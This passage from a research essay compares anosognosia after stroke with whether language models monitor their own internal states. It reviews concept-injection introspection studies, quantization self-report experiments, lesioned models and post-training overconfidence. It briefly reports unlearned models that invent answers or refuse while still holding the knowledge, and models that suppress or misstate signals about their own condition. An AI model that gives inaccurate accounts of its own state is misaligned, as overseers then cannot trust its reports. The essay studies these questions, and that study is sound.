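Or the comparator may compute the mismatch without the result reaching awareness. The main evidence comes from a patient known as GG. His right arm still worked, so researchers had him reach for targets with it while distorting his view of the movement. He made crude corrections, which means some part of his brain had registered the error. Yet he never reported noticing the distortion, his misses or his corrections.

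Preston and Newport think that a mismatch has to exceed a threshold before a person becomes aware of it, and that brain damage can raise this threshold. To test whether the threshold can move, they had 22 healthy people reach for a target while watching a cursor in place of their hand. After 80 practice reaches in which the cursor veered off by up to 10 degrees, people took 69% of cursor movements for their own, compared with 63% after practice with an accurate cursor, although they reached just as accurately. The shift was small, and the threshold would have to be extremely high to hide an arm's complete failure to move. But the result shows that people can become less aware of errors while their comparator is intact.

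Both explanations describe a monitor that worked before the stroke. With a language model, researchers first have to find a monitor, which must pick up information about the model and be able to affect what the model reports. Finding that information somewhere in the network isn't enough. Izawa and colleagues could read a model's numerical precision from its activations, but this doesn't show that the model monitors its precision, just as a fracture visible on an X-ray doesn't show that the bone monitors itself.

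### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used concept injection to create known internal states in Anthropic's Claude models and checked whether the models could report them.

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes on a long list of activations. Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer when a model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. The result is a rough pattern for bread, which Lindsey then added to the activations while the model was reading something else:

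new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so the model couldn't find the answer by reading it. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent and the model answered yes before naming the right concept. If the model had named the concept first, it could have inferred the injection from its own reply.

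Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection.

These rates make "yes" much more informative than "no". Suppose a model detects 20% of injections, never gives a false alarm, and faces 100 trials, half with an injection. It will correctly say "yes" ten times. It will say "no" the other 90 times, and 40 of those denials will be false. Some of the false denials Lindsey collected are strange. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

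The model also seems to need a hint about what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the comparator account. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer seems to depend on whether the word fits the network's earlier activations. Preston and Newport's volunteers made a similar judgement when they decided whether they or the computer had moved the cursor. The planted "intention" led the model to claim a word it hadn't chosen, much as the patient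 believes she has moved because her intention to move is intact.

This may be a different mechanism from the one that detects injected thoughts, because it was most sensitive to injections at an earlier layer. It checks single words, so a model could pass the check without being able to tell whether its program works.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest models with downloadable weights. At the best layer for each, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but they had only 30 and 50 uninjected trials, so the true false-alarm rate could be several per cent.

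The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept, naming it correctly in at most 14% of trials. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words with no visible connection to the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the conversation before asking the question, identification improved more than detection. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. Some guesses are right because the injected pattern also makes the model more likely to output the word for that concept.

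The control questions show how easily an injection can produce a false yes. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether somebody had injected a thought into Qwen itself, so a general readiness to agree can't explain the whole effect at that layer. At many other layers, however, it said yes just as often when asked whether somebody had injected a thought into a different model.

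The effect is also fragile. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes under Lindsey's strict criterion, though the same model named the right concept in up to 13% of Lederman and Mahowald's trials.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model that denies an injection may still carry a signal of it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5 Coder 32B during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on traces left in its stored results for the earlier text. When they simply asked whether they had injected a concept, the model's average probability of answering yes was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one.

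They then looked at the layers before the output using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, turning activations into word probabilities, to an earlier layer. This shows what answer would come out if the network stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

With a suitable prompt, more of this signal reached the model's answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a document that explained how information from earlier text could affect later answers and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%.

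This looks very much like the version of the comparator account in which the brain computes a mismatch but doesn't use it. But other results make it hard to believe that the document simply taught the model to use a working monitor. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient, asked after meaningless filler text, gave 84% accuracy, compared with 70% for the informative document. With Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Injections also shifted answers to factual questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In several conditions, they shifted these answers more than the answer about the injection. So the model may sometimes say yes because the injection has lowered its confidence in "no".

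Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced a route by which a signal of this kind could reach the answer. In Gemma 3 27B, they found "gate" features, patterns of activity that push the model towards answering no by default. Other features, called evidence carriers, respond to injected concepts and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a shared set of gates. The features that detect an injection overlap very little with those that identify the concept, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

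Denial is therefore the model's default, and post-training seems to reinforce it. Developers commonly train assistants to refuse harmful requests and to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing, and the model then detected far more injections:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Says yes with an injection | Says yes without one |
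|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model says yes about equally often with and without an injection, so its answers can't be used to detect one. Lindsey likewise found no net ability in the base models in that study. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published copies from each stage of training. Neither the base model nor the version trained to imitate good replies could tell injections from ordinary trials. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Training on only the better replies didn't produce the ability. Training on pairs from any one subject area produced it at least to some extent,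 so the model apparently didn't need training on introspection.

Post-training gave the models their ability to detect injections, whereas it made their calibration worse. It also produced their tendency to deny the injections, so there was no earlier period in which they detected injections and freely reported them. The suppressed signal in these models therefore has a different history from GG's.

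Macar and colleagues found their features in a separately trained approximation of the model. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead studied the original network's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which token it was. Three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, picked the right token 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Zou and colleagues chose the concepts and settings that worked best in earlier trials, so these rates are higher than a random concept would give. The Llama model also wrongly picked a token in 37% of trials with no injection.

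In each model, 32 "gate heads" affected whether it reported an injection, and one or two "router heads" affected where it located it. When Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads to their state from a run with no injection but left the location information in the router heads, the model tended to answer "none". They had deliberately produced the kind of failure that Preston and Newport attribute to GG, in which the network holds the information but the report doesn't reflect it.

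### The objection that models only detect oddness

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that experiments like these don't establish introspection. They set two conditions for it. The first is privileged access, where the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain. The second is second-order computation, where the report must come from a representation about the model's other representations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal states, as it does in every task, but nobody thinks it is introspecting.

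Some published evidence of self-monitoring does not show that models have privileged access to their own states. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, and found that the model could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could do as well or better using only the words' initial representations, before the network had processed them. When they grouped sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always named the larger group. They found the same problem in a study of how models resolve conflicts between a remembered fact and a false claim in the prompt. A classifier could predict the result from two names alone, such as "France" and "Rome".

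Concept injection does meet the condition of privileged access, because the text never changes. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but the experimenters leave its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they often reported an injection in the gaslight trials too. When they could also answer that somebody had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to something being unusual, and that this needn't involve representing their own states.

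Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change inside the network is introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change, doesn't go through the model's own output and isn't just the injected concept expressed as a word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid most of the dispute by claiming only that models can report an intervention, not that they monitor their own thinking in a stronger sense. There is some merit in counting detection as monitoring, since a smoke alarm that also responds to steam is still monitoring the air, even if it can't distinguish steam from smoke.

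Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. Such a rule could detect injections reliably, but few people would call that introspection. When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size as the concepts, the models located them less often than they would have by guessing, so the models aren't following a rule quite that simple. But a somewhat more complicated rule might explain the results, and success rates alone can't exclude it.

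However, the second condition may be too strict for the comparison with anosognosia. The comparator in Preston and Newport's account is fairly simple. It computes the difference between a predicted and an actual sensation, and the person becomes aware of the difference if it is large enough. It isn't clear that this involves a representation about other representations in the sense Singh and colleagues require. If it doesn't, a healthy person's awareness of movement would also fail to meet the condition, and a model could have a counterpart to the comparator without introspecting.

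The gaslight result matters more here because it concerns what information the signal carries. A mismatch in the comparator means that a particular movement did not go as intended. If a model's signal means only that something is odd, and a strange instruction triggers it as easily as tampering does, the model can't use it to identify what has gone wrong.

A different objection concerns the yes-or-no format. *Introspection or entropy?* examines 14 models with downloadable weights and finds that injections tend to weaken any confident answer. For example, models become less firm in answering "no" to whether the Earth is flat and "yes" to whether it is round. On average, injections moved the answer about an injected thought no further than the answers to such factual questions, although in some models they moved it much further and in others much less. When asked whether "oceans" had been injected,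 the models were also about as likely to say yes if the injected concept was "masquerades" as if it was "oceans".

Lederman and Mahowald can accept this last finding, since it is what one would expect if models detect injections without identifying them. The drift towards uncertainty is a more serious problem for the yes-or-no experiments. But Lederman and Mahowald report the opposite on their own factual questions, where injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no", so the drift may not be general. The drift also can't explain how Zou and colleagues' models found the right token out of ten, since becoming less sure of "none" doesn't help a model choose among the tokens. Those models weren't merely spotting an odd word either, because they did poorly when the concept appeared in the list as ordinary text.

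In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reproduces the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tests several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks these other explanations account for much of what looks like introspection. Outsiders can't inject concepts into the models that seem most likely to introspect, so in Shiller's view the companies that own them have to show that their models are different.

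That seems fair for Lindsey's results, which come from Claude models whose activations only Anthropic can alter, the newest of them from 2025. But the burden of proof depends partly on what one expects from training. Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect it to produce introspection by default. Anyone who does expect this, perhaps because a model that tracks its own states would be better at many tasks, will find the same mixed results more encouraging.

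*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, suggests a standard that may be easier to apply. A model introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. When models were asked to reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, they could appear to introspect while doing no better than an outsider. By this standard, it is useful to compare a model that detects an injection with another system given the same text, which could not work out anything about the injection.

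### How people know their own minds

These standards assume that people have the kind of access that models may lack. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that they do. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices, and that they give the explanations an observer would find plausible.

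The philosopher Peter Carruthers took this further in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*. He argues that people find out what they believe or have decided by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others, but with more evidence, including their inner speech and mental images.

If this is right, some of the contrast between people and models disappears. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models to Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, since both seem to have some real sense that something has happened but invent an account of what it was. A model that writes out its reasoning, reads that it has changed its mind three times and concludes that it is unsure would be doing roughly what Carruthers thinks people do with inner speech. Lindsey's criteria exclude this because the information passes through the model's output. So a model could fail every injection experiment and still know some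 things about itself in a way that many people do. Singh and colleagues set the inferential view aside, saying that it is easier to satisfy and isn't what people mean when they claim that models have introspective awareness.

The inferential view helps much less with Berti's patient. It concerns beliefs, reasons and decisions, and Carruthers accepts that people have more direct access to what they sense. The comparator checks whether a movement happened, which isn't a way of knowing one's own mind. A shopper who doesn't know why she chose a pair of stockings will still notice if her hand fails to pick them up. For this kind of monitoring, the difference between people and models is as large as it first appeared.

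### Whether the monitor is broken, partial or missing

Several post-trained models have a monitor, meaning only a process that tracks something inside them and can affect their reports. Izawa and colleagues thought that language models had probably never developed monitoring circuits. That may be true for numerical precision, but it is too sweeping if it also covers injected concepts. The monitor can reasonably be called partial, since it misses most injections in most models and provides little information about what it detects.

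Nobody injects concepts into a model in ordinary use, so it matters whether the machinery that detects injected concepts can do anything else. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that it can. In models trained to report low-level signals in their own activations, the components that detect anomalies also helped to report signals that arose naturally. This leaves open whether models use the machinery that way without such training.

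The evidence favours the view that language models have no monitor to correct their judgements of their own abilities. A counterpart to the comparator would have to produce a signal when an attempt was going wrong and lower the model's estimate of success. In Barkan and colleagues' multi-step programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident even on problems they went on to fail. They might have had an error signal that never affected their estimates, as GG's errors never reached his awareness. But the injection experiments don't support this possibility, because they test whether a model can detect a foreign pattern in its activations, not its own mistakes. A model that runs its program and reads the error message does get an error signal, but that signal is external and available to anyone who reads the message.

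"Broken monitor" is the hardest description to support because the same model must once have had a working one. Removing refusal shows that something in Gemma was holding detections back, but "suppressed" describes this better than "broken". Only Zou and colleagues' models clearly had a working monitor that then stopped working, and the researchers had switched it off themselves. To show that this can happen by accident, someone would need to find a model that detected injections well in an earlier version and badly in a later one, even though the injections still affected its output.

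## Whether anything in a language model counts as a lesion

Calling a monitor broken implies that something broke it. In Berti's patient it was a stroke, so doctors can compare her condition before and after it and locate the damage on a scan. They can also compare her with patients whose arms are just as paralysed but who know it.

A stroke large enough to cause anosognosia usually damages many parts of the brain, so one patient's scan can't show which damage causes the unawareness. Researchers therefore compare these patients with patients who know they are paralyzed. If strokes damage a region just as often in both groups, damage there probably isn't what causes the unawareness.

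### Lesion studies of anosognosia

Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, made this comparison in 174 people from Italy and Britain. All had had a first stroke in the right hemisphere and had little or no movement in their left arm. On Bisiach's scale, 95 scored 2 or 3 and the other 79 scored 0.

The researchers outlined each patient's damage on a standard brain and found three places where it was more common in the unaware group: the insula, the tip of the temporal lobe, and the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select movements. They then used software to lay each lesion over a map of the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions, and estimate which bundles the lesion had cut.

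Damage to four bundles of connections predicted anosognosia much better than damage to any single region. The bundles belong to three systems. One prepares movements, and another draws attention to things that are unexpected and important. The third, the limbic system, deals with emotion and memory and is active when people think about themselves. Pacella and colleagues compared the predictions using Bayes factors, which express how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. Adding any one of the four bundles to a model based on age, lesion size and other symptoms gave a factor between 180 and 571, while adding any one of the three regions gave a factor between 1.2 and 3.2.

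Considering all the bundles and regions together gave the best prediction of anosognosia, and damage to no single system could fully explain it. Pacella and colleagues conclude that poor monitoring of movement has to combine with trouble noticing what matters and revising beliefs about oneself. On this view, a patient needs both a faulty comparator and an outdated belief to remain unaware, so the two explanations aren't rivals.

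The study estimated the cut connections rather than observing them, and most of the scans were CT, which shows less detail than MRI. The unaware patients also had slightly weaker arms and more neglect on average, though the analysis adjusted for both. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, used a similar indirect method and also described damage to several networks.

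If anosognosia involves lost connections, at least in part, its counterpart in a language model could be a lost connection between the part of the network that holds some information and the part that produces the report, rather than a missing component. The difficulty with this comparison is that a connection must once have worked to count as lost.

### The dispute over the right hemisphere

Pacella and colleagues studied only right-hemisphere strokes, so their results can't show whether that hemisphere has a special role in anosognosia. Babinski suspected in 1914 that it might. If it does, one explanation is that the right hemisphere contains machinery for self-awareness. People who compare patients with language models would then have something fairly definite to look for in the models.

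Much of the apparent difference between the hemispheres may come from who gets tested. Researchers often leave out patients with left-hemisphere damage who have lost too much language for an interview. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 640 patients with left-sided damage. Of these patients, 145 went untested, mostly because of language problems. Among those tested, between 12% and 15% had anosognosia, but individual group studies reported rates from 3.6% to 50%. A study that used drawings found signs of anosognosia in 40% of patients, while an ordinary interview found it in only 10% of those who could take it.

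Some of the most useful evidence comes from a "lesion" that lasts only minutes. In the Wada test, sometimes done before epilepsy surgery, doctors inject a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one hemisphere to find out which side handles language and memory. The hemisphere stops working and the opposite arm goes weak until the drug wears off. In an early study, all eight patients could recall the weakness after left-sided injections, and none could after right-sided ones. Later studies found a smaller difference or none. One found unawareness in 94% of patients after right-sided injections and 86% after left-sided ones, another found 80% and 59%, and a third found 66% for both.

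Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, argues from the barbiturate studies that language problems and neglect do not fully explain the right hemisphere's larger role. Patients with neglect may still deny their weakness when the examiner moves the limb to the side of space they attend to. Simioni and colleagues emphasise that unawareness also follows left-sided injections. Both can be right, since the right hemisphere can contribute more without being the only one involved.

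Even if the right hemisphere plays a larger role, that wouldn't show that self-awareness happens there. Gainotti (2023) argues in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* that this hemisphere instead works more automatically and less consciously because language developed in the other one. The main evidence is that patients are more often unaware of neglect than of paralysis, although paralysis has more to do with the self. In one group of 57 patients, ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and only two showed the reverse.

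This argument is weaker than it looks because neglect is harder to notice than paralysis. A paralysed arm fails whenever its owner tries to use it, while someone who ignores the left side of a page may see nothing wrong with the page. But even without Gainotti's theory, there is little evidence for a single centre of self-awareness that a stroke can disable. So there is no obvious component whose counterpart we should expect a language model to have or lack.

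### Lesions made on purpose

Researchers can damage a language model far more precisely than a stroke damages a brain. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set some or all of the weights to zero in one component of one layer at a time. They repeated this throughout five small models with about a billion weights each, then scored the output for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

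Damage to early layers caused more problems with meaning and grammar, while damage to later-middle layers made the output less fluent. The pattern was similar across three model families, though the mix of symptoms mostly differed from that of human patients. In a model with seven billion weights, however, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Larger models apparently have enough spare capacity to absorb a small injury, so we may learn little about them from the exact location of the damage.

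Roll and colleagues scored the damaged models' language, not their awareness of its faults. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dramatic experiment that also did not test awareness. The researchers copied a 27-billion-weight model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in the copy with very large random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems. They told the model that some values in the copy were corrupt and let it inspect the weights and run tests. It found the damaged matrix and wrote new values, after which the copy solved 33% of the problems. The copy also regained 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks that were not used in the repair.

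The model that did the diagnosing was undamaged. Fan and colleagues compare this to a physician treating their own illness, but it was closer to a doctor examining an injured identical twin. Nobody asked the damaged copy whether anything was wrong with it, and it probably couldn't have given a sensible answer.

### The quantization experiment

In their anosognosia experiment, Izawa and colleagues put the question to the damaged model. This requires a model that can still answer after being damaged, as it usually can after quantization.

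Quantization rounds a model's weights, usually in groups that share a scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the simplest 4-bit method rounds to steps of 0.1 (0.7 divided by 7), so a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.0055 (0.7 divided by 127), and 0.337 becomes 0.336. The errors are tiny at 8 bits and considerable at 4, and they affect nearly every weight in the quantized layers, so quantization is more like a mild poisoning of the whole brain than a stroke.

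Izawa and colleagues made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used simple rounding and two more elaborate methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to choose values that disturb the model less. They then asked each version whether anyone had modified it, whether its weights were quantized, and whether each weight had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They asked each question in 240 ways to even out the effects of wording and option order, and turned off extended reasoning.

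The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the 16-bit versions. At 4 bits, the results varied widely with the quantization method. Qwen3 8B's output included more claims to be quantized, while the answers from Llama and Qwen3 32B hardly changed. First showing a model one of its own answers to an unrelated question made no consistent difference.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes at 4 bits to severely degraded performance, not to awareness. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3 8B very well, because its 4-bit versions lost only 1.3 points on average on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Qwen3 32B lost far more, yet its answers hardly changed. This mismatch also counts against the idea that Qwen3 8B noticed its condition, since the changes in the models' reports didn't follow the size of the deficit.

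### Where the information was

To find out whether the models contained any information about their precision that they could report, Izawa and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the three precisions. They gave all three versions of a model the same prompts and recorded the activations at the last token. Before the first quantized layer, the probes did no better than the 33% expected from guessing. Immediately after that layer, their accuracy was nearly 100%, and it stayed above 80% through the final layer.

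The models' writing contained much less information. When the 16-bit model read answers from each of the three versions, a probe on its activations identified which version wrote an answer just under 40% of the time.

Training made the model much better at identifying a text's source only when it could compare texts. Izawa and colleagues trained the 16-bit model to identify the source of a single text, and its accuracy rose from 33% to only about 38%. When it saw answers from all three versions side by side, it could pick out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but it still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit answers. So 4-bit damage does affect the text, but the effect is hard to detect without an undamaged example for comparison.

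The probe on the activations had the same advantage, because it learned from labelled examples of all three versions. A 4-bit model has no record of what its activations looked like at 16 bits. The patient, however, has decades of experience of moving her arm to compare with its current state.

Izawa and colleagues next tried to connect the internal signal to the models' answers. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, without changing the original weights. The same adapter had to produce the correct number of bits in all three versions of a model. Because the prompts were identical, it could do this only by using differences in the activations. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even with question wordings not used in training. When they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit models in place of the three versions, accuracy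 stayed at chance, as expected.

But the adapter had only learned to label a few particular patterns correctly, which is far from recognising that something is wrong. Izawa and colleagues had trained it on models quantized with GPTQ in groups of 128 weights. With 8-bit models made by either of the other two methods, it always answered "16-bit". Changing the group size sharply reduced its accuracy, and training on two methods together didn't solve the problem. The adapter also made some 16-bit models more likely to describe themselves as quantized or abnormal.

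The training gave the models a label that applied to one kind of damage, but it also made them answer general questions too briefly and slightly lowered their benchmark scores.

A state can be readable inside a model and absent from its reports even when the model is undamaged. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, took a pattern that earlier research had associated with pain and added it to the activations of three models while they did neutral tasks. A probe could tell this pattern from one for sadness at least 98% of the time, but the models hardly ever reported it. In two of the models, an adapter learned to report it on every new task. Izawa and colleagues found much the same gap between activations and reports as Ferrara did, so quantization is unlikely to have caused the gap in the quantized models.

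### A deficit without a lost monitor

The 16-bit versions couldn't reliably report their precision either, so quantization didn't remove that ability. For numerical precision, this supports Izawa and colleagues' view that models probably never had a monitor to lose.

A stroke that causes anosognosia paralyses the arm and also interferes with whatever would normally make the patient aware of the paralysis. Pacella and colleagues could separate these effects because 79 of their patients were paralysed but aware of it. Quantization produced the equivalent of the paralysis, but the equivalent of the unawareness was present before quantization. The experiment also had no counterpart to those 79 patients, because it included no equally degraded models whose self-assessments reflected the degradation.

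In many cases there was also hardly any deficit to be aware of. These are the average changes in MMLU-Pro scores across the quantization methods that Izawa and colleagues used:

| | Score at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 61.6 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | −0.1 | −4.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | −6.4 | −11.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −15.7 |

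Even these averages exaggerate the usual effect. Nearly all of Gemma's loss at 8 bits came from AWQ, which works poorly on that model, and most of Qwen3 32B's loss at 4 bits came from simple rounding, which lowered its score by 43 points. Otherwise, an 8-bit model performs about as well as the original. Its report that nothing is wrong with it would be inaccurate about its weights but roughly accurate about its abilities.

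The questions also tested knowledge that patients don't need in order to recognise a deficit. A person can be aware that her arm is paralysed without knowing which artery was blocked, and a model could likewise notice that it makes more mistakes without being able to say how many bits its weights have. It could also correctly report "4-bit" and still expect to succeed at everything it used to do. A closer test would measure whether a model's confidence falls when its performance does.

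Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, quantized a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and gave it 1,200 multiple-choice questions. At 4 bits its accuracy fell from 49% to 35%, while its average confidence in its answers stayed near 68%. This looks more like anosognosia than anything in the self-report experiment, because the model's confidence didn't fall with its ability. However, the model was already 19 points overconfident before quantization, which widened the gap to 33 points.

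Quantization can also lower a model's confidence. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) finds that 4-bit models are slightly less confident than the originals in most cases, with drops of 10% or more for some models on some tests. A quantized model can also keep its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama 3 8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. The chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one ranged across subjects from 64% to 68% at 16 bits, and from 62% to 71% at about 5 bits.

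These studies measured the probabilities that models gave to their answers, without having the models predict how well they would do. Still, the results suggest that quantization has no single effect on self-assessment. When a model's performance drops, its confidence sometimes drops by less and sometimes stays the same.

### Post-training as damage

Post-training is a more interesting candidate for a lesion because it seems to take away something that worked in the base model, its well-calibrated answer probabilities. Developers can measure the decline by comparing copies of the model saved before and after post-training.

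Post-training changes weights all over the network, whereas a lesion is local. The comparison can still be useful, because Pacella and colleagues found that anosognosia itself depends on damage to several systems at once. But we can't reason from the location of the change as we can with a lesion. If someone restored the base model's weights in a few layers of a post-trained model, and good calibration came back while the new abilities remained, post-training would look much more like a local injury.

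It also doesn't matter that developers carry out post-training deliberately, because intent doesn't determine which mechanism stopped working. A surgeon who removes brain tissue to stop seizures also makes a lesion on purpose, and the Wada test produces unawareness by design.

The objection based on what post-training adds is much stronger. A stroke destroys tissue regardless of what it does, whereas post-training keeps changes because they raise a reward, and most of them make the model better at something. Roll and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training, showed 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions in the lesion experiments. Base models ramble and go off topic even without lesions, which may explain part of the difference, but the result is still not what one would expect if post-training were an injury.

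To explain why a model lost calibration in post-training, we should ask what the reward favoured, whereas after a stroke we ask what the damaged part used to do. If raters preferred confident answers, or the scoring gave no credit for admitting ignorance, then the model learned to be overconfident. Training may have worked as specified without destroying anything.

Unlearning is post-training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, from a finished model. Developers know what they tried to remove and can compare the model with the version from before unlearning, so this is the nearest thing in post-training to a targeted deficit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that some unlearned models don't reliably say "I don't know" when asked about what they were trained to forget, and that some change their answers when the question is reworded. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting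 and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, warns that a model may invent an answer to replace the one it lost, or refuse to answer while the knowledge is still there. It proposes "honest ignorance" as the goal instead.

Language models invent answers even about things they never learned. So when a model invents a replacement for knowledge it has lost, this doesn't show that unlearning damaged a monitor, although the model does resemble a patient who confabulates after losing a memory. A correct "I don't know" doesn't show that a model has noticed its loss either. *Unlearners Can Lie* gets better admissions of ignorance by training the model's internal states towards a pattern associated with refusing. This is sensible, but it means that both the honest and the dishonest models may be doing what their training encouraged.

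### Bad monitoring learned from bad feedback

People without brain damage can also become worse at noticing their own errors. This happened to Preston and Newport's healthy volunteers after they practised reaching while seeing an inaccurate cursor in place of their hand.

Each volunteer did the experiment twice, once after practising with an accurate cursor and once after practising with an inaccurate one, in varying order. The inaccurate cursor veered left as often as right, so its errors cancelled out on average and gave the volunteers no reason to change how they reached. After each practice session they made 56 more reaches, with the cursor off by 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees, and said each time whether they or the computer had controlled the cursor.

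Averaged over both sessions, the volunteers accepted the cursor as their own 93% of the time when it was accurate, 86% when it was off by 4 degrees, 55% at 8 degrees and 28% at 12. The increase in acceptance after noisy practice didn't differ reliably between small and large errors. So the volunteers had become more willing to say "that was me", as the threshold explanation predicts, but hadn't clearly become worse at telling large errors from small ones.

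This is a closer match than a stroke for the overconfidence that comes from post-training, because a healthy system received unreliable feedback about its performance and came to judge that performance more leniently, although it had not changed. Similarly, Cacioli's measurements show that a model's confidence can separate right from wrong answers to some degree, whatever its overall level. Training that raises a model's overall confidence could leave most of this ability intact.

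The match is imperfect because the volunteers started with a working comparator, whose threshold could rise. As discussed in the previous section, there is little evidence that language models have a comparator for their own mistakes, and without one they have no threshold to raise.

The feedback also differed in that Preston and Newport's cursor was as likely to veer left as right, while a rater who prefers confident answers pushes a model in one direction. Preston and Newport mention earlier experiments that come closer to this. When a cursor drifts gradually further to one side, people adjust their reaches without realising it. If they then see where their hand really went, they deny that the movement was theirs.

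Developers could run a version of this experiment on a language model. They would train several copies on the same problems, grading some copies accurately, some with random errors and some with errors that favour confident answers, until all the copies solved the same number of problems. If the copies whose grading favoured confident answers were the worst at recognising their own mistakes, biased grading would be a way to produce something like anosognosia in a model without a lesion.

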